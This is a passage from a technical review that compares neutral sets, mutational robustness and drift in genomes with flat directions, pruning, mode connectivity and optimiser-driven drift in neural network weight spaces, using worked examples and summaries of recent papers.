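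Gan and Isola also turned the finding into a training method. They made up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched standard reinforcement learning methods, though part of the gain was superficial. One model answered 87 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Of those 87 points, 19 came from problems it could already solve but had answered in the wrong format, and 12 from problems it had previously got wrong.

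Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then got them without changing any weights. They added random numbers, fixed for each copy of the model, to the scores it assigns to possible next words, so that each copy favoured some words over others. Selection and voting stayed the same. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight model from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent. Noise in the weights gave 74.7 per cent with the same number of copies and 80.7 per cent with five times as many. Voting among several answers sampled from the unchanged model gave 77.7 per cent.

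In a larger comparison with equal numbers of copies, the two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases, and each was better in three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues also approximated the effect of weight noise as a shift in the word scores, calculated from the gradient. This reproduced about 90 per cent of the changes in the model's choice of word.

These results undermine the argument that the voting gains must come from expert models hidden near the trained weights. They don't overturn Gan and Isola's count, which involves single noisy copies and no voting. Dufour and colleagues accept that there may be useful structure near the trained weights. Their language experiments also stop at 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola's count goes up to 32 billion.

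Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer another explanation, that the trained model already has the abilities and needs only a push to use them. To supply the push, they trained one list of numbers for each layer, and the model adds the same list to its internal state for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent. A common fine-tuning method reached 74.5 per cent, but in one of the models it had over 200 times as many adjustable numbers. For nine specific behaviours, such as answering in a given language, they then measured how far the push could change in size and direction before it stopped working.

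If random noise works by happening to supply such a push, it should succeed more often where a wider range of pushes works. Gröger and colleagues tried 300 random weight changes for each behaviour in each model. They found a lasting improvement in none of the quarter of cases with the narrowest range, and in only 17 per cent of the quarter with the widest. This fits their account, but it is only a correlation.

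Gan and Isola suppose that steps of this size hardly change the average loss. If so, all three accounts imply that these flat directions are weak or untested, because the steps can still change performance on a particular task by several points.

### Does "removable" mean "unconstrained"?

Removing a weight sets it to zero, so a weight can be removable and still tightly constrained. If the loss is 50w², the minimum is at w = 0, so removing the weight doesn't raise the loss, but moving it to 1 raises the loss by 50. Conversely, in the two-weight network whose minima lie on ab = 1, moving along that curve doesn't change the loss, but setting either weight to zero makes the network output zero for every input.

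Changing part of a genome can also have different effects from deleting it. A cell may do well without a protein but badly with a misshapen version that sticks to other molecules. Some DNA matters for its length, so changing its letters is harmless but deleting it is not. *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes* also compared deletions with natural variants in 925 yeast strains. In a given condition, the genes whose deletion affected growth did not overlap significantly with the genes whose natural variants affected growth. Deleting a gene is therefore a poor guide to the effects of its natural variants, although studies of natural variants miss many small effects.

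A pruned set of weights is also a joint choice. Suppose a network computes (w₁ + w₂)x and the correct answer is 2x, so that, with inputs whose average square is 1, the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². At the minimum (1, 1), removing one weight costs 0.5. Removing both costs 2, twice the sum of the separate costs. In general, removing weights i and j from a minimum costs about

½H_ii w_i² + ½H_jj w_j² + H_ij w_i w_j

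where H is the Hessian. *Optimal Brain Damage* ignored the last term, which is the part of the cost that belongs to the pair.

If the remaining weight can adjust, it moves to 2 and removing the other no longer raises the loss. Either weight can then be removed, but only if the other stays and compensates. The loss constrains their sum, so neither weight can be singled out as the unconstrained one. Most successful pruning involves this kind of compensation. When Huang and colleagues let surviving components take on any positive multiplier, instead of one between 0 and 1, a 7-billion-weight model pruned by 20 per cent recovered about 2 of the 4 points of accuracy it had lost.

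The genetic counterpart of the last term is epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on another. If one deletion cuts growth to 90 per cent of normal and another cuts it to 80 per cent, the expected growth with both is 72 per cent. Growth well below that is a negative interaction, which often means that each gene partly compensated for the loss of the other. *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* reports about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions among about 23 million yeast double mutants. Only 4 per cent of the combinations interact, but each gene has more than 5,000 possible partners, so a typical gene has about 200 interactions.

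A gene or weight is irrelevant if removing it makes no difference, no matter what else is missing, and redundant if removing it makes a difference only after its backup is gone. Removing one part at a time cannot distinguish irrelevant parts from redundant ones, and the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all.

Redundancy can also decrease without any visible change. *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* (Lenski, Barrick and Ofria, 2006) describes an RNA virus that evolved in conditions where several viruses usually infected the same cell, so each could use the others' working parts. The viruses lost some of their own robustness to mutation. The network with w₁ + w₂ = 2 can similarly lose robustness. It computes the same function at (5, −3) as at (1, 1), but removing the first weight raises the loss by 12.5 instead of 0.5. How much of a network someone can remove therefore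 depends on where its weights are in the neutral set, as well as on what the network computes.

The last difficulty is that rare inputs barely affect the average loss. If one word in a thousand belongs to a calculation, and pruning raises the loss on those words by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.002. This can happen in practice. Pruning made Huang and colleagues' largest model better at predicting ordinary text but worse at mathematics. They also pruned models made up of many "experts", groups of units that process only some of the text. The experts that the text used least lost the most units, which is efficient but does harm if the rare inputs matter.

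Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, seem especially vulnerable to pruning. *OBC-Prune* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard pruning methods reduce their accuracy far more than that of ordinary models at the same level of pruning. These methods choose what to remove by running the model on a small sample of text, often general web pages. These pages may never activate the parts of the model used for extended reasoning, so those parts look dispensable, just as *PDR5* looks dispensable when there is no drug to pump out. Two earlier methods that used the models' own written reasoning as the sample recovered much of the lost accuracy.

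## Are equally good solutions connected to one another?

A neutral set can form one connected region or a scatter of isolated points. This determines whether a process that moves in small steps can get from one solution to another. A population can't reach an equally good genotype by single mutations if every route passes through genotypes that selection removes. Biologists have studied routes that avoid such genotypes since 1970. Since 2018, machine-learning researchers have found low-loss paths between separately trained networks, although the paths are seldom straight.

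### Connected neutral sets in genomes

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith compared protein evolution to a game in which the player changes a word one letter at a time and every step must be a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Proteins evolve in a similar way through protein space, the set of all possible chains of amino acids. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness*, recount his argument that evolution can proceed smoothly only if working proteins form connected networks in this space. Each protein therefore needs at least one neighbour, a protein one amino acid change away, that works as well or better in some environment. If a protein has N neighbours, the share of them that work must exceed 1/N.

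There are 1,900 ways to change one amino acid in a chain of 100, and only one of them needs to be acceptable to meet this requirement. The P450 enzyme that Bloom and colleagues mutated tolerated about a third of such changes.

The same reasoning gives a condition for large connected neutral sets. Start from one genotype, list its neutral neighbours, then list theirs, and so on. If each genotype adds fewer than one new genotype on average, the list soon stops growing. If each adds more than one, the list can grow until it covers much of the neutral set, just as an infection spreads when each case causes more than one other. A sequence of L letters from an alphabet of K has (K − 1)L neighbours, so the condition is

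ρ > 1/((K − 1)L)

where ρ is the average mutational robustness of the genotypes with that phenotype.

Greenbury and colleagues checked this condition on short RNA molecules, whose letters pair up when the strand folds. The phenotype is the pattern of pairs, which standard software predicts from the sequence. There are 16.8 million sequences of 12 letters, and each has 36 neighbours, so the threshold is 1/36, or 2.8 per cent. About 85 per cent of the sequences don't fold, and the rest fold into 57 structures, which contain an average of 0.26 per cent of all sequences each. If sequences were assigned to structures at random, a neighbour would be no more likely than any other sequence to have the same structure. A sequence with a typical structure would then have about 0.09 neutral neighbours on average, so most would be isolated.

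In the actual folding model, most structures are above the threshold. Robustness falls only slowly as structures become rarer, so even a rare structure can have a large connected set. The same was true of two simplified models of how proteins fold and assemble. The reason is that a sequence's neighbours are much more likely than random sequences to fold the same way, since changing an unpaired letter usually leaves the existing pairs in place. This advantage shrinks with distance and has disappeared by seven mutations in the 12-letter molecules.

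A neutral set that meets the condition can still be disconnected. Turning a C–G pair into a G–C pair requires changing both letters, and changing either one alone breaks the pair. A stem of n pairs therefore splits the neutral set into about 2ⁿ parts, often of similar size. With three pairs there are about eight parts, and no series of single neutral mutations leads from one part to another, although all the sequences fold into the same structure.

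### Low-loss curves between trained networks

Two trained networks are connected if a continuous path between them in weight space keeps the loss low. In the two-weight network that computes abx, the weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the correct answer x. Any continuous path between them must pass through a = 0, where the output is zero for every input and the loss is ½, so the two solutions are disconnected.

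Adding a second hidden unit connects the two solutions. The network now computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and a₂ starts at 0, so setting b₂ to 1 doesn't change the output. Next, a₁ falls from 1 to 0 while a₂ rises from 0 to 1 at the same rate. With a₁ at 0, b₁ can move from 1 to −1 without changing the output. Finally, a₁ moves from 0 to −1 while a₂ returns to 0 at the same rate. The sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ equals 1 throughout, so the loss stays constant.

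In 2018 two groups, one led by Felix Draxler and the other by Timur Garipov, found such paths in full-sized image networks. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a search along curves of the form

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two trained networks and t runs from 0 to 1. The third weight setting, ψ, pulls the curve towards itself, and the researchers train it to lower the loss along the curve. Draxler's group used a chain of intermediate points instead. Its algorithm, AutoNEB, keeps adjusting the points until the chain approaches the best low-loss route, according to *Deep Model Fusion* (2023). The loss stayed almost constant along the paths that both groups found, and the name mode connectivity comes from the use of "modes" for separate minima.

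The search has a lot of freedom because ψ has as many parameters as the network. The search's success shows that low-loss regions extend far through weight space, but most curves between two trained networks would still cross regions of high loss.

### Straight lines and matched units

A straight line leaves nothing to adjust, so it is a stricter test. Researchers measure the loss barrier between networks A and B, which is the furthest that the loss on the line rises above a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

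B = max over λ of [L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

The straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a large loss barrier, partly because their hidden units are in different orders. Suppose network A computes |x| with two ReLU units whose incoming weights are 1 and −1, and network B has the same units in the opposite order. Halfway between the two networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. Reordering B's units to match A's removes the barrier.

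In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in the order of units explain most barriers, and that if networks are wide enough, some reordering of one network's units will almost always make the barrier small. A year later Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues published Git Re-Basin, a set of methods for finding a good order. They found lines of nearly constant loss between separately trained image networks, but only when the networks were very wide. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) report in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that reordering did not remove enough of the barrier on CIFAR-10 until the hidden layers were 32 times the usual width in one design and four times in another. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) confirm in *BUMP* that the barriers remain large at the usual width and at twice that width.

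Transformers have symmetries besides reordering. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers. If the normalisation between layers depends only on the list's length as a vector, rotating the list and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the output unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) combines such rotations with reordering. Its best method learns the combination that gives the lowest loss near the middle of the line between two networks, without changing what either network computes. The paper tests this method on small Transformers that classify images and on small language models of the GPT-2 type. The table gives the loss barriers.

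| Method | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Language, GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Reordering and rotation, from the weights alone | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned reordering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier between the image models disappeared. The barrier between the language models fell by 90% to 0.41, which is still substantial because the worst model on the line between them has about 1.5 times their perplexity.

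Adding one bend to the path removes most of the remaining barrier. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained similar language models on five collections of text, matched them in the same way and added a trainable midpoint to the path between them. For models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the barrier fell from 0.26–0.45 on straight paths to 0.04–0.06 on bent ones. Models trained with Muon, a newer method that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, gave similar results.

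*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) also found straight low-loss paths between models whose layers contain several "experts", after matching the experts and then the units inside each one. Four experts can be ordered in 24 ways, and the order their method chose ranked between second and fifth best on average. However, they gave different random starts only to the expert layers and kept the rest of the Transformer the same, so these models had much less room to differ than fully separate ones.

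Ito and colleagues skipped the matching and made the networks wider instead. The network halfway between two that were 32 times the usual width was 2.7 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the originals. The loss barrier was also small after they rescaled the outputs to correct the model's confidence.

A simple case shows why width can be enough. Suppose two networks each use a different half of one wide hidden layer and have zero weights elsewhere. Averaging them halves every unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so each network contributes a quarter of its original output. The averaged network therefore ranks the classes as the sum of the two networks' scores would. Ito and colleagues found something close to this in real wide networks, whose weights use few of the available directions and so barely interfere with each other. This condition no longer held when they weakened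 weight decay, the pressure in training that keeps weights small. A level line between two networks can therefore mean that they fit side by side, rather than that they are the same network with its units reordered.

### What does a low-loss path prove?

Two solutions can be joined by a path of low loss and still compute different functions. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes the shape of an object in a picture and x₂ describes the background. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training and the correct answer is x₁, the loss is zero wherever w₁ + w₂ = 1. A straight line of such solutions joins (1, 0), which uses only the shape, to (0, 1), which uses only the background. On a picture where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the output changes from 1 to −1 along that line, although the training loss stays at zero.

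In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to rely on different cues. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on the original photographs ignored it. The researchers counted two networks as having the same mechanism if the same changes to the input left their losses unchanged. This is a test of behaviour, so two networks could pass it and still work differently inside.

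Lubana and colleagues easily found curved paths between networks with different mechanisms, along which accuracy on the chosen kind of image stayed high. Accuracy on images with a misplaced box changed along the way. They proved that such networks are always connected by a low-loss path if they have enough spare parameters. Straight lines between them had barriers, even after matching. They therefore conjectured that if two networks have no low-loss straight line between them, after allowing for symmetries, their mechanisms must differ. They proved this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer. The converse is false, as the example with shape and background shows.

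Their attempt to retrain the networks supports the conjecture. They took a network trained on data in which 60 per cent of images had a box and fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The network still depended on the box, classifying 98 per cent of images correctly when the box was in the right place and 24 per cent when it was in a random place. They then added a penalty that pushed the weights to where a barrier separated them from the original network, and another that made the network's internal responses to images with and without boxes more alike. Accuracy was now 72 per cent with the box in the right place and 73 per cent with it in a random place. The method needed both penalties, so a barrier alone is not a reliable way to change what a network has learned.

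The conjecture is also hard to apply, because nobody can check every symmetry of a large network. Theus and colleagues found that a barrier of 0.45 remained between image Transformers after reordering. It could have been read as a sign of different mechanisms, but it vanished when they allowed rotations. A barrier may therefore mean only that the matching method was not good enough.

Separately trained networks may also differ in ways that no exact symmetry explains. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studied networks in which some weights have fixed random values, so that hidden units are no longer interchangeable. Even so, the same unit often ends up with a different role in separate training runs. The inputs to a layer tend to vary in only a few directions, so a unit that receives no input from one pixel can often recover its value from others. Many settings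 of the weights therefore give nearly the same outputs on the inputs that occur, but quite different outputs on other inputs.

The clearest case of different strategies separated by barriers comes from language. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied models that another team had made by fine-tuning the language model BERT many times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the random initial weights of the final layer. The resulting models fell into two groups, with nearly level loss along straight lines between models in the same group and barriers along lines between models in different groups.

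The groups also made different mistakes. One tended to accept any second sentence that reused the words of the first, so it could accept that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat". The other used sentence structure, but it had shortcuts of its own. Group membership predicted a model's score on these test sentences much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. The loss barriers appeared on the ordinary sentences of the training task, so they gave a clue to how the models would behave on unusual ones. Juneja and colleagues also tried reordering one model's units to match another's, but their method found no better order than the existing one. They acknowledge that a better one might exist.

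Other properties of a network can also change gradually along a path where the loss stays nearly constant. Zhang, Kim and colleagues connected a language model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. Along the path, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, while the stable rank of one weight matrix, roughly the number of directions over which its effect is spread, rose from 61 to 140. On text from a different source, models along such paths had a lower loss than the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Kiss and colleagues found a small peak in accuracy on ordinary test images partway along a path. In networks 16 times the usual width, moving a tenth of the way towards a matched partner raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, while moving the same distance in a random direction had no effect.

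### Populations need the paths, but training runs do not

In evolution, every genotype along a path must belong to a living organism. A population spreads along a connected neutral set as mutations accumulate, and its members come to have different neighbours. Greenbury and colleagues explain that larger connected sets border on a wider variety of other phenotypes, so a population that drifts through one can reach new traits that no single genotype could reach by one mutation. Similarity between neighbours keeps neutral sets connected, but it also slows this exploration, because two neutral neighbours tend to be able to mutate into many of the same phenotypes.

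A training run needs only a route from its random start to one good solution. Researchers constructed the curves described above after training, and the two networks at the ends of a curve would be useful even if the networks between them had never existed. The closest biological counterpart to averaging two networks may be a cross between two lineages. Both parents can be healthy while their offspring are infertile or fail to develop, because the offspring inherit a mixture of genes that have never worked together.

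Even where a path exists, training may not follow it. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned their own copies of BERT for a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and again found two groups with different strategies. With further training, some models near the boundary moved from the group that used shortcuts towards the one that handled reordered words better, while models in the middle of either group moved further into that group.

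## What moves genes and weights when the objective is indifferent?

A genome or a network can move through a connected neutral set without changing its fitness or loss, but something has to move it. In genomes, mutation keeps producing new variants, and genetic drift determines which of the equally fit ones spread. Training has no mutations, so if a network's weights move along a flat direction, something in the training procedure must be moving them, such as the step size, the random batches or the weight decay that many engineers add.

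### Unused genes decay

Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans cannot, because our gene for the enzyme that carries out the last step is broken. *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates* reports that monkeys, apes and humans have lost seven of the gene's twelve exons, the stretches of DNA that encode the protein. Comparing the remnant with working copies dates the breakdown to about 61 million years ago. Guinea pigs lost the ability separately, about 14 million years ago, and lack two exons and part of a third. Teleosts, the group that includes most living fish, have no recognisable remnant of the gene.

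Biochemists are still investigating why the broken gene spread. The main argument, according to *Vitamin C and Cardiovascular Disease*, is that the species that lost the working gene were under no selective pressure to keep it. An animal that eats plenty of fruit and leaves gains little by making more vitamin C.

Once selection no longer removes broken copies of a gene, mutation damages the gene far more often than it repairs it. Suppose 500 different single-letter changes would each disable the gene. After one of them spreads through the population, the other 499 can do further damage, and only a handful of changes can undo the first. Random drift determines when each change spreads.

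Mutation also has smaller biases. With the method Bloom and colleagues used to mutate their P450 enzyme, 64 per cent of the mutations turned A into G or T into C, and only 4.5 per cent did the reverse. Such biases determine the make-up of neutral DNA. If mutation turns a G or C into an A or T twice as often as the reverse, G and C will eventually fill a third of the neutral positions, whatever the population size.

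Useful traits can decline for a similar reason. Bloom and colleagues took an enzyme that engineers had optimised and let it evolve for 16 generations under a milder requirement. Its activity, its stability and the amount that cells produced all fell. Far more sequences encode a barely adequate enzyme than an excellent one, so random mutations tend to reduce an enzyme's performance to the minimum that selection enforces.

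### Why large populations become more robust

Two genotypes can be equally fit and still differ in how many of their mutants survive. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen showed that, because of this difference, large populations gather on genotypes whose neighbours are also neutral.

Suppose five equally fit genotypes form a star. The hub can mutate into each of the other four, and each of those can mutate only back into the hub. All other mutations are lethal. The hub has four neutral neighbours and the others have one each, so the average number of neutral neighbours is 8/5, or 1.6.

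In a small population with rare mutations, each new variant disappears or takes over before the next one arises, so the whole population has one genotype at a time. A move from the hub to a particular outer genotype is as likely as the move back. The population therefore spends a fifth of its time on each of the five genotypes, and its number of neutral neighbours averages 1.6 over time.

A large population occupies all five genotypes at once. Let h be the share of individuals on the hub and q the share on each outer genotype. The shares settle when, at every genotype, the combined share of its neighbours is the same multiple ρ of its own share:

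ρh = 4q and ρq = h

These equations give ρ = 2 and h = 2q, so a third of the population is on the hub and a sixth on each outer genotype. The average number of neutral neighbours is now ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2. The number ρ is the principal eigenvalue of the matrix that records which genotypes are neighbours. Van Nimwegen and colleagues showed that ρ equals the average number of neutral neighbours in any large population at equilibrium, as long as genotypes outside the neutral set are much less fit. The mutation rate does not affect ρ.

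An individual on the hub has no more offspring than any other, but fewer of its offspring die of harmful mutations. This advantage is weak, only a fraction of the mutation rate, so drift overwhelms it in a small population.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters that had to fold into a given shape. They listed a connected neutral set of 51,028 sequences. These sequences had an average of 12.0 neutral neighbours out of a possible 54, and the principal eigenvalue of their network was 15.7. Populations reached an average of 15.7 neutral neighbours wherever they started, as long as the population size multiplied by the mutation rate was at least about 500. Below that, the average was lower.

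How common a neutral genotype becomes depends on how well connected its part of the network is, as well as on how many neighbours it has. Smerlak (2021), in *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk*, analysed Maynard Smith's word game, in which 2,268 four-letter English words form one connected set. At equilibrium, a large population would have 90 per cent of its members on 420 of those words. SAYS and SEED each have 21 neighbouring words, but SAYS would be 10,000 times as common because it belongs to a much better connected part of the set.

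Large populations can be worse than small ones at exploring a neutral set. In Smerlak's simulations, populations of 1,000 almost always found a way from WORD to GENE but rarely got from OPUS to ARTS, whose route runs along a narrow ridge far from the core. Populations of 100 were more likely to reach ARTS, because the larger ones soon became trapped in the core.

Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, proved that a large population ends up more robust than the average genotype in its neutral set if mutation is equally likely in both directions, genotypes outside the set have zero fitness, and genotypes inside it differ in robustness. If mutation is biased towards genotypes with few neutral neighbours, the population can end up less robust than the average.

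The P450 experiment was the first laboratory test of the theory. A large population of enzymes ended up tolerating more mutations than populations of one. In each generation of the large population, Bloom and colleagues tested 435 mutants and passed on all that worked. To imitate a small population, they tested a single mutant per generation and returned to the previous sequence if it failed. This rule keeps a lineage on fragile sequences for longer, as happens in a uniform population. They ran 22 of these single-mutant lineages for 25 generations.

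The gap arose because the single lineages lost robustness, while the large population stayed within a few percentage points of the common ancestor throughout. The ancestor came from a similar large-population procedure, which may be why it was already robust. Bloom and colleagues ran only one large population, but its results were steady over 15 generations, so they are unlikely to be a fluke.

### When a lower, flatter peak wins

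In the star, all five genotypes were equally fit. Robustness can also beat a real difference in fitness. Suppose genotype A makes 2 copies of itself per generation and 90 per cent of its mutations are lethal, while genotype B makes 1.8 copies and only 40 per cent of its mutations are lethal. If a copy carries a mutation with probability U, the surviving copies number

A: 2(1 − 0.9U) and B: 1.8(1 − 0.4U)

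At U = 0.1, A leaves 1.82 and B leaves 1.73, so A does better. At U = 0.5, A leaves 1.10 and B leaves 1.44, so B does better. They break even at a U of about 0.19.

Claus Wilke and colleagues tested how mutation rate affects competition between digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), they derived 40 pairs of populations from 40 ancestors and kept one population of each pair at four times the mutation rate of the other. They then had organisms from the paired populations compete. According to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, which re-examined the experiment, the faster replicators lost once the mutation rate was high enough. Wilke and colleagues called this result "survival of the flattest". Wilke and Adami (2003) add that under some conditions a population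 can raise its average fitness by becoming more robust to mutations, even while its individuals replicate more slowly.

The switch could matter for some proposed antiviral treatments, which use drugs to raise a virus's mutation rate until it dies out. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* points out that a virus might resist such a drug by becoming more tolerant of mutations.

### Gradient descent along an exact symmetry

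Gradient flow, or gradient descent with infinitely small steps, never moves the weights along an exact symmetry, where the gradient is always zero. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², write e for ab − 1. Then

da/dt = −eb and db/dt = −ea

so the rate of change of a² − b² is −2aeb + 2bea = 0. Whatever value a² − b² has at the start, it keeps throughout training. If training starts at (2, 0.1), the value is 3.99, and the only point on the same branch with ab = 1 and a² − b² = 3.99 is about (2.06, 0.49). The loss determines the product of the weights, and the starting point determines how they share it.

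Genetic drift moves neutral variants as readily as any others, but minibatch noise alone does not push weights along a direction of exact symmetry. The symmetry holds for each training example separately, so the gradient of every batch is zero along that direction.

Finite steps do. If g is the derivative of the batch's loss with respect to the product ab, one step of gradient descent changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. Multiplying out gives

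new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (a² − b²)

The gradient is tangent to the curve on which a² − b² is constant, so each straight step along it leaves the curve and makes the two weights slightly more equal in size. If the training answers are exact, g shrinks to zero as the fit improves, and the movement stops. If they contain random errors, g keeps fluctuating, and the movement continues until a² = b².

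Weight decay acts more directly, subtracting a small fixed fraction of every weight in addition to the gradient step, so the larger weight loses more. With a strength of 0.01, the two-weight network ends with both weights at about 0.995, close to (1, 1). The table compares these effects when the weights start at (2, 0.1) and the learning rate is 0.01.

| Training method | What happens to a² − b² |
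|---|---|
| Gradient flow | stays at 3.99 |
| Full training set each step, exact answers | falls by less than 0.1%, then stops |
| One example per step, errors with variance 1 | halves about every 7,000 steps |
| 64 examples per step, errors with variance 1 | halves about every 440,000 steps |
| Full training set, weight decay of 0.01 | halves about every 3,500 steps |

Weight decay also shrinks dormant weights, which is the closest thing in a network to the decay of an unused gene. But mutation scrambles the gene's sequence, while weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same proportion and so preserves their ratios.

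Adam, the adaptive optimiser, can move weights along a symmetry even without noise or weight decay, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. At a = 2, b = 0.1, the gradient for b is 20 times the gradient for a, so plain gradient descent changes mostly b, while Adam at first changes both by similar amounts. If the changes stayed equal, a − b would stay constant and training would end near (2.33, 0.43).

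### Does the noise select flat minima?

In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the two-weight experiment with a learning rate of 0.01, one example per step and random errors in the answers. Each run dropped quickly onto the curve ab = 1, then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started.

The usual explanation treats stochastic gradient descent as gradient flow on a modified loss:

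L + (η/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradient)

In the two-weight network, the second term is proportional to a² + b² where ab = 1, so among those points it is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, proved that this term removes every continuous symmetry except rotations, but keeps discrete ones such as swapping two hidden units. They conclude that results based on conserved quantities hold for stochastic gradient descent only when the learning rate is infinitesimal. With Adam, rotations are no longer symmetries either.

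For any two layers of a ReLU network, Ziyin and colleagues derived a condition that holds wherever the modified loss has a minimum:

η(G₁ − G₂) = 4γ(‖W₁‖² − ‖W₂‖²)

G₁ and G₂ are the average squared gradients of the two layers, ‖W₁‖² and ‖W₂‖² are the sums of their squared weights, and γ is the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, training evens out the gradients of the layers. With weight decay and negligible noise, it evens out the weights. An experiment with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 gives evidence that the extra term affects real networks. When the learning rate was lowered partway through training, the gradients grew, as one would expect if the higher learning rate had been keeping them small.

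In the two-weight network, small gradients and low curvature occur together, so the noise looks like a preference for flat minima. With several outputs, they may not occur together. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem exactly for linear networks of any depth with errors in the training answers, measuring sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Training selects the flattest minimum only if the errors are equally large and independent across all outputs. If some outputs have larger errors than others, it selects a sharper minimum, and a large enough imbalance can make that minimum arbitrarily sharp.

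Each output contributes to the average squared gradient in proportion to the variance of its errors, while all outputs count equally toward sharpness. Training can therefore reduce the average squared gradient by lowering curvature for an output with large errors, even if that leaves high curvature for one with small errors.

Xu and colleagues also found that sharpness rose with the imbalance in small nonlinear networks, including Transformers. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they used the whole training set at every step, which removes the batch noise. They suggest the same effect could make language models sharper, because words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. Their theory covers small learning rates and describes where training should end up, but not how it gets there.

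Arditi and colleagues studied the same effect in the weights themselves. Their network has two linear layers, and the correct output is the input plus random errors. Infinitely many pairs of layers compute the same function, since the second layer can undo any stretching by the first. The theory predicts that the first layer will stretch each input in proportion to the fourth root of the error variance in the corresponding output, so 16 times the variance gives twice the stretch. Experiments closely matched this prediction. When the researchers rewrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged, training shrank the weights to zero instead. The way a network's parameters represent its function can therefore change which solution training selects.

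In further experiments by Arditi and colleagues, the learned weights departed from the theory's predictions when the inputs and the errors each varied more in some directions than others, and those directions did not line up.

The optimiser also affects which minimum the weights move towards. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) analyses training after it reaches a connected set of minima. Reaching the set takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and moving along it takes a number proportional to 1/η². When the training labels contain random errors, stochastic gradient descent moves towards the minimum with the smallest sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, while Adam moves towards the one with the smallest sum of the square roots of those entries.

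Suppose the Hessians at two minima have diagonal entries (1, 1) and (3, 0). The sums of the entries are 2 and 3, so stochastic gradient descent favours the first minimum. The sums of their square roots are 2 and 1.73, so Adam favours the second, which concentrates the curvature in one weight. Li, Wen and Lyu found that Adam needed less data than stochastic gradient descent when the correct solution used few inputs, but did no better at a task that required low-rank matrices.

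The results above all concern slow movement within one connected set. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied jumps between separate valleys early in training. They trained networks on handwritten digits, stopped at various points and continued from each using the full training set for every update, so that the weights slid to the bottom of whichever valley they were in. Later starting points led to flatter valleys until the weights stopped changing valley, after which the final networks all made nearly the same mistakes. With higher learning rates and smaller batches, the weights stopped changing valley later and the final solutions were flatter, though accuracy on new images varied little.

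Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how minibatch noise depends on curvature. The noise is strong in sharp valleys and weak in flat ones, so the weights tend to leave sharp valleys and stay in flat ones. As training enters flatter regions, the noise fades and the jumping ends. Genetic drift does not weaken in this way, because chance affects who reproduces just as much where most mutations are harmless as where most are lethal.

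### Mutation as noisy gradient descent

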